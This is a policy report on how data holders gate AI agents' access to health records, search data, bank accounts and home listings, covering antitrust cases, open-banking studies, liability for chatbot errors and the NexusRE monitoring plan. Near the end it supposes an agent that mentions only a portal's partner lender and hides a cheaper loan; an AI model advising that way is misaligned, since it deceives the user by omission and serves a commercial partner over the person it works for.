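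Epic and Particle both use Carequality, a network for exchanging records. Each request includes a stated purpose, and "treatment" gets the broadest access. Judge Buchwald's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) recounts the dispute mainly as Particle alleges it, as judges must at that stage. In March 2024 Epic filed a complaint with Carequality that Particle's customers were labeling requests made for other purposes as treatment. Around the same time, Epic stopped answering requests from 34 customers, about a fifth of Particle's total. Epic first said the cause was technical, then confirmed that it had acted deliberately.

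Epic also began requiring a committee of its own customers to approve each new Particle customer. Particle says approval had taken less than two days but now often took more than a month. It says the policy applied only to Particle's customers, who also had to acknowledge that Epic offered other ways to get the records. One customer, XCures, reportedly said Epic would restore its access only if it stopped using Particle. XCures switched to another supplier and soon regained access.

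Epic's concern was partly justified. Particle dropped two of the three customers at the center of the complaint after concluding that their requests were not for treatment. According to Epic, one had used the records to find potential plaintiffs for class actions. Carequality barred both customers for 12 months and put Particle under extra supervision for six months. But it cleared the third customer, subject to some confirmations, and found that Particle had not hidden who was requesting records. It also ordered Epic to adopt "clear, objective criteria" for deciding what counts as treatment, though it did not think Epic had treated Particle differently from others.

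In September 2025 Buchwald dismissed Particle's claim that Epic conspired with others, because the complaint described decisions Epic made alone. She let Particle proceed with its claims that Epic monopolized or tried to monopolize the market. She called Epic's explanation "highly persuasive", but she could not choose between two plausible accounts before seeing evidence. Particle also had more facts in its favor than most rivals that are refused data, because Epic had been answering the requests and allegedly offered to resume if customers dropped Particle. MedCity News (2025) reported that no earlier antitrust case of this kind against Epic had gotten so far.

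Buchwald limited the first round of evidence to whether Epic and Particle compete in a separate market for insurers. Brendan Keeler, a health data specialist quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*, said the case depends, for now, on how the market is defined. Most of the 34 customers were not insurers, which weakens the link between the blocks and the market Particle says Epic wanted to control.

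Keeler (2025) wrote in *Epic's Two-Front War* that the evidence-gathering was "deadlocked" in December 2025, but thought that documents Texas had obtained from Epic might help. Landi (2025), in *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*, reports that the state sued Epic that month, also accusing it of restricting parents' access to their children's records. Neither case appears to have produced a final decision on whether Epic broke the law.

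A later lawsuit shows why record holders want to check recipients. Epic accused the company SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain, then dropped its claims against it in June 2026. By then SelfRx was saying that it did not know who had taken the records, according to Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*. If so, a network has to verify who is behind each request, in addition to approving the company once.

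A company that competes with the recipients is a poor choice to run such checks alone. Carequality's remedy was more balanced, because it required written criteria and, for the next six months, made Epic process new customers within two weeks. The same approach would suit AI agents, since a data holder can delay an agent's approval for months without formally refusing it.

### Google's search data

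The 2025 court order in the US search monopoly case gives Google's competitors access to pooled data without requiring customers to request it. Google must supply some of its search index and user data at marginal cost, but it can withhold advertising data. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, Google must also supply competitors with search results and text ads, and a technical committee helps the government enforce the order.

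Only "qualified competitors" can get the data. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, they must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no security risk to the United States, and present a plan to compete in general search or search advertising. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* describes the last condition more broadly, as competing with Google "in search or AI". A general assistant that answers questions by searching the web should qualify under either description, but the maker of a home-buying agent would struggle to show that it plans to compete in general search.

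A specialist developer might try to get the data from a qualified competitor instead. In a brief on the final wording, Google (2025) opposed letting recipients sell or share the data, arguing that this would defeat the order's purpose and endanger users' privacy. It also objected that the government's definitions would make too many companies eligible. The two sides are still arguing about how to carry out the order, and Google has told the trial court that the government's proposed measures go beyond what the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

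Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. In October Google asked the court to overturn the finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google succeeds, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis. The two sides jointly asked the court to hear oral argument as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

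### The rules compared

| Rule | Who may request | Which data | Price | Read or act | Who approves recipients | Can an AI agent's maker qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rules | Licensed firm, with the customer's consent | Payment accounts | Free | Both | National regulator | Yes, with a license or through a licensed firm |
| EU financial data proposal | Authorized firm, with the customer's permission | Mortgages, savings, investments, some insurance | Reasonable compensation | Read | National regulator | Probably, unless it is a gatekeeper |
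| EU Data Act | The product's user, or someone acting for them | Data from connected products | Free to the user; recipient may pay | Read | Nobody | Yes, unless it is a gatekeeper |
| Digital Markets Act, user data | The user, or a company they authorize | The user's data on a gatekeeper's main services | Free | Read | No license needed | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act, search data | Search engines | Anonymized search data | Fair and reasonable | Read | The Act sets the test; the Commission enforces it | Only if its product counts as a search engine |
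| UK Act of 2025 | Set by regulations | Customer and business data | Set by regulations | Both possible | Set by regulations | Possibly, once a scheme exists |
| Australian Consumer Data Right | Accredited firm, with the customer's consent | Banking, energy and some other lending | Free | Read; actions await a declaration | Competition regulator | Yes, with accreditation or as a representative |
| US health records | The patient's app, and others with a lawful purpose | Electronic health information | Free to patients; others may pay | Read | No license needed for patients' apps | Yes, for its own user's records |
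| Google search order | Qualified competitors | Search index and user data | Marginal cost | Read | US enforcers, with a technical committee | Probably, if it competes in general search |

### Why these rights do not open home listings

A customer's right to data works because the holder can match the customer to a record, such as a bank account. A buyer who wants to see 10,000 homes for sale has no record linking them to any of those homes.

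Giving sellers the right instead would not solve the problem. Suppose each seller could send their listing to any agent, and 30% of sellers did. The agent would then have listings for 3,000 of the 10,000 homes and could not tell the buyer whether a better one was among the other 7,000. A bank customer's agent, however, can give useful advice about one account even if no other customer takes part.

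Pooled data is also harder to price. A bank that hands over one customer's transactions for free still has the rest of its business, but a listing service that hands over its whole database for free has given a rival nearly everything it sells, and brokers might stop paying for the service. A rule for pooled data therefore needs to specify what recipients may do with the copy and how the holder recovers its costs. The Google order could set a low price partly because Google had broken the law, and that reason doesn't apply to a listing service that hasn't.

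A right to one's own credit file lets an agent explain that file, but a new company would need millions of files to build a competing credit score.

Of the laws compared here, Britain's 2025 Act could most easily be used to open home listings, because it gives ministers power over business data. The government has named home buying as one of the industries where it might use smart data. Ministers could in theory require estate agents to publish asking prices and property details in a standard format, much as Australian banks publish mortgage rates. They would have to decide whether the duty also applied to the portals that collect the listings, and who would pay to keep the records accurate.

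## What happens to competition when data are opened or closed?

After governments made banks share customers' data, investors put more money into new financial companies, and British businesses found more new lenders. The effect of brokers keeping homes out of a shared listing database is less clear, because most of the studies come from companies with a stake in the answer. No study appears to have measured how competition among AI agents changes when a data holder admits or excludes them, so banking and housing are only a rough guide.

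### Open banking and new companies

Open banking policies let bank customers share their account data with other companies. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, examined 168 countries and found that 49 had adopted their main policies by October 2021. They checked whether venture capital investment in financial startups rose after a country adopted its policy, compared with countries in the same region that had not yet done so.

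The main estimates cover 21 countries where investors already funded such startups, from 2011 to 2021. After adoption, the number of deals rose by about 36%, and the amount invested rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. For the median country, that meant an increase from 19 to roughly 26 deals a year, and from $89 million to about $214 million invested.

The policies that compelled banks to share data accounted for the increase in investment. Before the policies, investment had not been growing faster in the countries that adopted them. Afterward, it rose for startups in lending, payments and consumer finance, but not for cryptocurrency companies, which have little use for bank records. A general enthusiasm for financial technology would probably have increased investment in cryptocurrency companies too.

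Venture capital reflects what investors expected, though, not whether the startups won customers or lowered prices. Countries also chose when to adopt data-sharing policies, and those whose residents were more comfortable sharing data tended to adopt them sooner. The United States had no binding policy in those years and still attracted far more venture capital than any other country, so new companies can enter without a mandate. But voluntary access can be unreliable. PocketSmith, a budgeting service, reported that the data aggregator Yodlee's connections to Canadian banks had a median success rate of 44% in mid-2023.

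### Who gained when lenders shared information

A British rule provides a cleaner test because it applied to only some businesses. From 2017, the nine largest banks had to share a business customer's account and loan records with other lenders if the customer agreed and had annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues took businesses with sales between £10 million and £40 million and compared those below the limit with those above it, before and after the change.

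The rule raised an eligible business's chance of borrowing from a new lender in a given year by 1.36 percentage points, about a quarter of the 5.3% average. The gain appeared only among customers of the nine banks. It came mainly from non-bank lenders, and businesses that borrowed from them later paid less interest.

Businesses that had no earlier lender saw no measurable gain. Shared records help a business only if they make it look like a good risk, and businesses that look like good risks often have a lender already.

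Older research on credit registries also finds both benefits and harms. Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer (2007) found that, across 129 countries, private credit was higher relative to the size of the economy where lenders shared information. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) studied a change in Argentina that forced lenders to reveal their negative assessments of borrowers. Lenders cut credit to struggling firms even when they learned nothing new, because they expected other lenders to pull back.

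To see how the gains might be distributed, Babina and colleagues built a model and applied it to financial advice and mortgages. For advice, every customer benefits because the data are used only to make the product fit better. For mortgages, about 60% of the least risky borrowers share their data and almost none of the riskier ones do, so lenders treat a refusal as a mild warning sign. With British attitudes to privacy, many people refuse simply because they value privacy, and even the riskiest borrowers are better off because more lenders compete for them. If the desire for privacy falls below about 85% of the British level, some borrowers end up worse off.

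AI agents could push a market in that direction by making data effortless to share. If nearly every buyer's agent attached two years of bank records to a mortgage application, a buyer who withheld them would seem to be hiding something.

### Why studies of private home sales disagree

Some brokers close off listing data by selling a home privately, or by marketing it privately before putting it in the listing service. People disagree about whether this raises or lowers the sale price.

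Zillow, which earns money by showing listings to the public, says that sellers lose money when they market homes privately, while Compass, which promotes private marketing, says that they gain. Zillow's *Off-MLS Home Sellers Left More Than $1 Billion on the Table* put the typical loss at 1.5% in 2023 and 2024, and its *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026) put it at 1.3% over three years, or about $4,230 a home. The Close's *Compass and Zillow Clash Over Private-Listing Price Data* (2026) contrasts Compass's figure with a court filing for Zillow by the economist Lawrence Wu. Bright MLS found no price difference, according to Williams's *Do Your Own Research* (2026).

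Two studies come from outside the industry. Darren Hayunga of the University of Georgia analyzed sales in the Dallas-Fort Worth area. *Aging and Housing Returns*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper by Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang, used sales from most US states.

| Study | What it counted as private | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2023–2025 | Sales reported within a day of entering the listing service, with both sides represented by one brokerage office; also some sales never listed there | 1.3% lower |
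| Wu, for Zillow, 2022–2025 | Similar sales with Compass on both sides | 4.8% lower |
| Compass, 2025–2026 | Homes that began as private or "coming soon", even if the public saw them later | 4.6% higher |
| Bright MLS, six months | Homes that began inside one brokerage; about 90% later sold as "active" or "coming soon" | None |
| Hayunga, 2002–2022 | Homes under contract within a day of entering the listing service | 1.7% higher before 2020, no clear difference afterward |
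| Amornsiripanitch and colleagues, to 2018 | Every sale that they could not match to a listing | Returns 0.18 percentage points a year lower |

Zillow and Compass could both be right, because they studied different homes. Zillow looked at homes that sold privately. Most of the homes in Compass's study were first marketed privately, then sold through the listing service. Mischa Fisher, Zillow's chief economist, objects that these homes had failed to sell privately (Kearns, 2026, *How Dueling Real Estate Data Studies Are Shaping Private Listings Fight*). Bright MLS studied a similar group and found that those homes took 37 days longer to sell.

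#### Homes that differ in ways the data miss

Zillow compares each sale price with its own automated estimate from three months earlier, adjusted for local price changes. Suppose it values two houses at $400,000, but one has a leaking roof and sells quickly in a private deal for $390,000, while the other sells publicly for $400,000. The method would record a 2.5% loss from selling privately, even though the leak caused the whole difference. This kind of error is plausible because Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that older owners sell more homes in poor repair and are more likely to sell outside the listing service.

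Compass's analysis may have the opposite problem. It covered 70,809 sales and controlled for more than 50 variables, but Compass's real estate agents may recommend private marketing for homes that are attractive in ways those variables don't measure. The analysis also left out homes that never sold. RISMedia reports that an earlier Compass study found a gain of 2.9%.

Hayunga compared homes within areas of about one square kilometer, using more than 700,000 transactions. He attributed the higher prices of privately listed homes to a "negotiation discount" on public listings, where buyers can see price cuts and push for more. According to HousingWire, privately listed homes in his data were about 20% less likely to have a price cut. The premium was no higher when one brokerage represented both sides, which counts against the idea that conflicts of interest determine the price.

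In 2020 NAR began requiring brokers who advertise a home publicly to put it in the listing service within one business day. According to HousingWire, the premium Hayunga measured then fell to about 0.9%, which he could not distinguish from zero. The result may not apply outside Texas. The Real Deal (2026) reports that local agents think the state's high property taxes and the absence of sale prices from its public records encourage private sales. By August 2026 Hayunga's paper was no longer available on the site that had hosted it.

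Sponsors also differ in what they count as a benefit. Redfin, which has a deal to show Compass's "coming soon" homes, estimated that sellers who stand to gain most would value gradual marketing at 1.2% to 2.4% of their home's price. That figure comes from a model and includes the value of privacy and convenience, so it is not an estimate of how much more a home would sell for. *On-MLS Study*, by Gillen, Schneider and Sturtevant, compared more than a million sales and favored the listing service, but two of the three worked for Bright MLS. The comparison also included homes that owners sold without a broker.

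#### The Illinois reform

The Philadelphia Fed paper avoids some of these problems by following the same house from one sale to the next, which removes the effect of fixed features such as size and location. A gap of 0.18 percentage points a year comes to about 2% of the price over the average 11 years of ownership. But 38% of the sales counted as private, far more than brokers sell that way, because the group also includes sales by owners and records that failed to match.

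More persuasive evidence comes from a change that sellers did not choose. In April 2016 MRED, the Chicago listing service, created a private network that let brokers show a home to all of MRED's subscribers without advertising it to the public. The share of sellers over 75 who used the listing service then rose by about 10 percentage points relative to other states. Before the reform, these sellers earned 0.83 percentage points a year less than sellers aged 36 to 45, and afterward they earned 0.40 points less. Relative to the trend in other states, the gap narrowed by 0.26 points.

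The reform therefore seems to have helped older sellers, though it does not show how private marketing affects the average seller. It also helps explain the current dispute, because it involved the network that MRED and Compass opened to brokers nationwide in 2026. In 2016 the network brought homes out of individual brokers' private circles, but critics now fear that it will draw homes away from the public. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a Compass executive's statement that more than a third of the company's Chicago listings went through the network. A partly open database can widen or narrow access, depending on whether the homes in it would otherwise have been marketed privately or publicly.

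Even a reliable price effect would not measure the harm to competition, because if a seller gets $4,230 less, the buyer pays $4,230 less. None of these studies measures the wider loss, which occurs when the household that would have valued the home most never hears about it, or when brokers lose clients because they lack access.

### Known arrangements with AI assistants

The table gives examples of arrangements between data holders and AI products, all made public by companies or the press. It does not measure market share. ChatGPT appears often, which may partly reflect how much attention its deals get.

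| Sector | Data source and AI product | Exclusive? | Who controls the display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US homes | Zillow, Redfin and Realtor.com in ChatGPT | No, the three compete there | Zillow controls its panel; Realtor.com limits its app to previews |
| US homes | HouseCanary and Google's search features | Unknown | Unknown |
| Homes in Spain, Italy and Portugal | Idealista in Claude | Unknown | Unclear; Idealista decides what it supplies |
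| French homes | Orpi with ChatGPT, Claude and Google; partly still planned | No | The assistants, under Orpi's plan |
| US bank accounts | Plaid in ChatGPT | No, Plaid serves many apps | ChatGPT |
| UK credit scores | Experian in ChatGPT | Unknown | Experian |
| US credit reports | Credit Karma in ChatGPT | Unknown | Shared; any application for a loan takes place in Credit Karma |
| Legal research | LexisNexis in Harvey | Yes among outside AI companies, according to Alexi | Harvey |
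| Legal research | Westlaw in Thomson Reuters's own CoCounsel | In-house | Thomson Reuters |

Legal research is the most closed sector in the table. The two leading publishers supply data to their own products, and one also supplies a company in which its parent has invested. In home search, several portals compete inside ChatGPT, but all of them depend on it to reach its users.

### Two ways the market could concentrate

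A data holder can favor its own agent or a partner's. Rivals may still exist, but they work from worse records, like a legal agent without a citator. The customer then has no real choice, even if many agents are available.

Concentration can also develop among the assistants. If most people start every search in one of two or three general assistants, data holders must accept those assistants' terms to reach customers. Suppose a home portal earns $10 from each buyer an assistant sends it. If the portal refuses the assistant's terms and every buyer uses another portal, it loses $10 per buyer, so it would pay a fee of almost that much. If half of the buyers would open the portal's own website instead, it loses an average of $5 per buyer and would pay no more than that.

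In this calculation, the amount an assistant can charge per buyer does not depend on its market share. If its users never look elsewhere, an assistant with a tenth of all buyers could charge as much per buyer as one with half of them. A regulator that looks only at the number of users could therefore miss the problem. The portal also has some power, because an assistant without good listings may lose users.

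*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes two directions the market could take. In "agentic walled gardens", a company gives people a free assistant but restricts which businesses' agents it can deal with, much as phone makers control their app stores. The company could screen out fraud, rate the agents and insure users against mistakes. But a person might have separate assistants for work and home that cannot coordinate. In an open "web of agents", any agent could transact with any other. That would encourage competition, but no single company would keep out fraud.

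*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The AI models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. This suggests that opening a market to every agent will not necessarily reward the best product. However, the simulation did not compare open markets with closed ones, because every agent could use the same platform. The businesses were also invented, and the models are now old.

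*SYLVA* (2026), a design for an open market of AI agents, argues that a single model cannot easily take over services that depend on live private data, or on companies that have conflicting interests and cannot merge their records. Listing services and banks fit that description, which is a reason to doubt that a few assistants will take over every service. But this argument comes from designers of such a market and is not based on evidence from one. An assistant can also control access to customers without owning any of the data.

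*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that markets of AI agents are likely to emerge by accident, because changing their design would require many parties to act together. Home portals face a similar problem, since each gains by joining the most popular assistant even if all would be better off with several assistants of equal size.

Opening data can reduce concentration among the companies that hold it but increase concentration among AI assistants. A rule that makes every bank share records with any authorized company helps small developers, but it also lets a company with a large assistant add bank records to the data it already has about its users. Babina and colleagues found that only 18% of open banking policies required the companies receiving data to share data in return. The EU's Data Act avoids adding to the largest platforms' advantage by excluding them from receiving data under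 its sharing rules.

### What banking and housing can tell us about agents

The banking studies support letting customers send their own records to outside companies, including those that make AI agents. They show that new companies and lenders respond, and that the gains may not reach people with thin or poor records. But the data end in 2021, before AI agents were widely used. The studies also cannot show whether a new rule would produce many competing agents or mostly strengthen the assistants people already have.

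We can learn little about pooled data, such as home listings, from studies of open banking, because open banking moves one customer's records at a time. The housing studies cover pooled listings, but they measure the prices sellers received when human brokers limited who could see a home. An AI agent might find privately listed homes that a buyer would otherwise miss, or it might work for the one brokerage that can see them. These possibilities would have opposite effects on competition, and the existing price data don't show which is more likely.

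The US listing market could provide a better test because it is fragmented. If listing services admit AI agents at different times, researchers could compare regions before and after, as Babina and colleagues did with countries. They could track how many agents serve each region, what brokers charge and how long buyers search. The listing services would have to publish the dates and terms of their decisions, and researchers would have to check that the regions that admitted AI agents early were not already the most competitive.

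## Who answers when an agent misuses or misreads gatekept data?

When a business's chatbot misleads a customer, the business is probably liable, as courts in Canada and Germany have held. But no court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI agent misreports a record from another company's database. A database holder's access controls can help settle such a dispute, because they show who asked for the record and what the holder sent. They also give the holder power over agents that may compete with its own.

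### How controlled access helps

A listing service may never find out who scraped a listing from a public page, but it knows which company makes a licensed agent and has a contract with that company. The license can limit the purposes for which the agent uses the records, and a log of the agent's requests can show whether it stays within those limits. Suppose a company licensed to help buyers search for homes requests records of every home sold in the region since 2005. That looks more like collecting training data than helping a buyer. The listing service can then audit the company and, if necessary, end its access.

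Credit bureaus must already check their customers' purposes, and under several open-data laws a regulator approves the companies that receive data.

A log covers only the requests that pass through the data holder's system. Victor Lund of WAV Group told Kearns that a chatbot's browser extension can see every page a real estate agent opens, including confidential listings. This doesn't require a stolen password, and it "looks completely like normal behavior" to the listing service. If licensed access is too slow or expensive, more people will use methods like this that leave no record.

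### Project NexusRE

On June 12, NorthstarMLS and REcore (2026) announced Project NexusRE, a planned system for controlling and monitoring how AI products use US home listings. NorthstarMLS is a listing service that covers most of Minnesota and parts of Wisconsin and North Dakota. REcore is a technology company that grew out of California Regional MLS. Art Carter runs both REcore and California Regional MLS.

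NorthstarMLS came up with the idea for Project NexusRE, holds the rights to the patent applications and invested the first $2 million, according to Real Estate News' *NorthStarMLS, REcore unveil ‘Project NexusRE’* (2026). WAV Group's AI team built the software, and REcore hosts and sells it to other listing services. Only brokerages and listing services can invest in REcore.

The most detailed description of NexusRE is Lund's *The MLS Governance Layer for the AI Era* (2026), a white paper that promotes the project. A listing service's rules are currently spread across contracts, policy documents and separate computer systems, so an agent might get a record through a data feed even though a connector would block it. NexusRE would apply one set of rules to every website, app, feed and agent that requests data.

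Suppose a brokerage's AI agent asks for all homes in Minneapolis under $400,000, with photographs and showing instructions. NexusRE would check the agent's identity, role, purpose and permissions. It might release the prices and photographs but withhold the showing instructions.

Under the credit scheme Lund describes, the system would also charge products more for using more data, and brokers may earn credits when someone uses their listings. If each record cost one cent, comparing 500 homes would cost $5 and looking at 20 would cost 20 cents. This would reward the people who supply the data, but give an agent's maker a reason to make it search less thoroughly.

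According to Autobound's copy of a REcore release (2026), NexusRE was moving into early (alpha and beta) testing by July 29. No general launch appears to have followed, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

Two parts of the plan look difficult. The first is using software to enforce the "apparent control" rule for listing displays. Software can easily block the release of a seller's phone number, but this rule depends on what a reasonable consumer would understand, so someone would still have to interpret it. The second is showing brokers, as the developers promise, how their data is used after it leaves the listing service. NexusRE could record what it sent to an agent, but it could record what the agent then told a buyer only if the agent's maker reported this or accepted an audit.

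### A sold home reported as available

Suppose the sale of a house closes on Thursday. On Friday morning a buyer in another city asks an AI assistant whether the house is still for sale. The assistant says it is, and the buyer spends $1,400 on nonrefundable flights and a hotel to see it. The mistake could have happened at any of four points.

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who is most exposed |
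|---|---|---|
| The seller's broker did not report the sale | The listing service still had the house as active | The broker |
| The connector used an old copy | The listing service had "sold", but the connector sent "active" | The company that runs the connector |
| The assistant misread the record | The connector sent "sold", but the assistant wrote "available" | The assistant company |
| The buyer ignored a warning | The assistant gave the record's date and said to call the broker before traveling | The buyer, at least in part |

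The buyer sees only the assistant's answer and may need a lawsuit or a regulator's help to get the other records. If one of the companies kept no log, it may be impossible to tell whether the error came from a stale copy or a misreading.

#### Contract

The buyer probably has a contract with the assistant company but not with the listing service. The assistant's terms of service probably disclaim accuracy and limit what the company must pay, though consumer law may override some of those terms. The companies' contracts with one another may then decide who bears the cost. For example, the connector's operator might have promised to reimburse the assistant company for losses from stale data. *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026), on LawCareers.Net, reports that a British legal taskforce expects contracts to settle the question in many cases.

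#### Negligence

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

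British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it rejected. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list for legal scholars, described the decision as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial.

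The home buyer could make a similar argument against a portal whose chatbot misreported the portal's own listing. A claim against a general assistant would be harder, because the assistant was passing on someone else's information. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the provider of an AI app that had given a user the wrong address for a university campus. The app had promised to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the court required proof that the provider was at fault, and that the app's promise did not bind the provider. Clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards have helped Chinese providers defend against such claims.

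In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, drew a similar distinction in a statement on English law that does not bind courts. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company is more likely to be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf or adopts what the chatbot says. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. But a company that offers a home-search feature would have trouble using that argument, because it is easy to foresee that a buyer might rely on an outdated listing.

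Zillow's app in ChatGPT would be a harder case because both companies present information on the same screen. If Zillow's panel shows a home as sold but ChatGPT's text beside it describes the home as available, the buyer's complaint is mainly about OpenAI. If the panel is out of date and ChatGPT repeats the outdated information, Zillow looks more responsible. In the United States, Zillow might rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over information that others supply. Courts have not settled whether that law protects answers an AI model writes.

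The listing service would be hard to sue for negligence. US courts often limit claims for purely financial losses, and they may find that the service owed no duty to a stranger who used another company's assistant.

#### Consumer and licensing law

Consumer law can apply even if the buyer has no contract with the company. In May 2026 a German appeals court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. A consumer association had sued under Germany's unfair competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and ordered the company to stop making the claims. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final as of June because the court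 had allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

DLA Piper found no similar US decision at that time. Only the government can enforce the US federal ban on deceptive business practices, but many states let consumers sue under their own laws. A company that advertises "live" listings but shows day-old copies would be more exposed to deception claims than one that displays the time of its last update.

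California passed a law in 2025, AB 316, that prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the loss or that the buyer was partly at fault.

Responsibility is clearest when a licensed brokerage runs the agent. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026) says that if an AI tool gives consumers inaccurate information, the licensee and the supervising broker are responsible, "not the technology provider". It also tells licensees to verify advertising claims about availability. Mississippi's regulator, MREC (2026), likewise holds licensees responsible for their work, whatever tools they use. These regulators can discipline a broker, but the buyer may still have to sue to recover the $1,400.

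If a buyer lost $1,400 and a court found them 25% at fault for ignoring a warning, the award would be $1,050. A lawyer could cost more than that, so the buyer would probably have to use a small claims court or give up. Few buyers would pursue a claim, which leaves companies with little financial reason to prevent such errors. Regular audits could reveal a pattern that no single buyer would notice. If 2,000 buyers a year each lost $1,400, the total would be $2.8 million.

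### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

A database holder often writes the access rules, decides whether an agent has broken them and sets the punishment. REcore's dispute with Homes.com shows how quickly a holder can act. On October 21, 2025, REcore sued CoStar, which owns Homes.com, over $887,500 in unpaid fees for California listings, and said it would cut the feed 11 days later, on November 1. Real Estate News (2025) reported that CoStar and California Regional MLS had renewed their agreement within two days. Homes.com had agreed to pay about $2 for each listing it displayed, according to REcore (2025), so REcore may have had a good case for collecting the money. But a startup facing the same deadline might have to accept a doubtful bill, because its product would be useless without the listings.

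The conflict is greater when the data holder also sells AI agents. The first two agents planned for NexusRE prepare market reports and estimate home values from similar recent sales. A startup that sells a competing valuation agent might have to send its requests through NexusRE. REcore could then see which neighborhoods the startup's customers care about and how heavily they use the product. Lund's paper presents learning from users' questions as a benefit of industry ownership, because the knowledge would stay with brokers and listing services.

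Lund and the project's backers say ownership by brokers and listing services keeps the system neutral. It might keep the system fair to competing brokers, but an outside company whose agent helps buyers do without a broker has less reason to trust the system. Joint ownership by competing brokers also carries the antitrust risk seen in *Associated Press*. *A voluntary MLS alliance could reshape data licensing terms* (Davis, 2026) proposes that listing services set minimum rules and negotiate licenses jointly. This raises the same antitrust concern, although it could spare developers hundreds of separate negotiations.

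#### Notice, reasons, appeal and equal terms

Doorify MLS, a listing service in North Carolina, has written a data agreement that focuses on prohibited uses instead of listing every approved one. Its chief executive, Matt Fowler, told Real Estate News that this leaves room for new products. Developers can check an idea against the prohibited uses before they build it, without waiting for the listing service to add it to an approved list.

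If the holder accuses an agent of a breach, it should cite the rule and the log entries that support the accusation. A developer can't fix a problem described only as "suspicious activity." Fastcase's dispute with Alexi is partly about whether a notice was too vague to act on. In an emergency, the holder could block the agent first and explain within a day, but a dispute over fees can usually wait a month.

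The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms is a useful model. It requires platforms to give business users reasons for a suspension and, normally, 30 days' notice before ending their service. All but small platforms must also have an internal complaints process. But the regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through a platform, and was not designed for agents that read a database. The European Commission proposed repealing it in 2025.

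An appeal does little good if the board that blocked the agent also hears the appeal. Fowler thinks state real estate commissions should have the final say on AI data rules. The commissions have experience with consumer protection, but they mainly oversee licensed brokers, and their members often come from the industry. An independent arbitrator who knows about data security might judge technical disputes better, especially if the decisions were public.

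Under equal terms, the holder's own agent would have to follow the same rules, pay the same fees and accept the same audits as outside agents. The holder should keep competitors' logs away from the staff who develop its own agent. An auditor could test for equal treatment by sending identical requests through the holder's agent and an outside agent, then comparing the speed and completeness of the results.

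### Agents with divided loyalties

An agent can use accurate data and still give advice that serves the data holder. Suppose a portal gives an agent free listings and earns $400 whenever a buyer takes a mortgage from its partner lender. The partner offers 6.8% on a 30-year loan of $300,000, and another lender offers 6.6% with the same fees. The agent mentions only the partner, so the buyer pays about $1,956 a month instead of $1,916, or roughly $480 more a year. The portal's logs would contain no error, because every figure the agent gave was correct.

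An agent's maker that fears losing a portal's listings may keep the agent from recommending the portal's competitors, even if the portal never asks it to. Disclosure can help, but a buyer who reads that the portal "may receive compensation" still won't know that a cheaper loan exists. An auditor could learn more by giving the agent the same buyer's details with and without the commercial arrangement and comparing its recommendations.

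A human broker who represents a buyer owes that buyer legal duties of loyalty, but the maker of an AI agent does not automatically owe its users the same duties. A duty of loyalty could require the maker to rank options by the user's interests and to say when it has not searched an important source. The duty would be harder to enforce where the user's interests are unclear, for example if one house is cheaper and another has a shorter commute.

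#### The case for user-controlled agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that people need agents they control. They expect agents run by dominant platforms to increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen the companies that already lead the market. They propose public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, common standards for safety and for connecting services, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

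In the mortgage example, a user could tell such an agent to compare all available lenders and ignore commissions. The user could also move the agent's saved preferences to another service, so the agent's maker would have less power to exploit the user.

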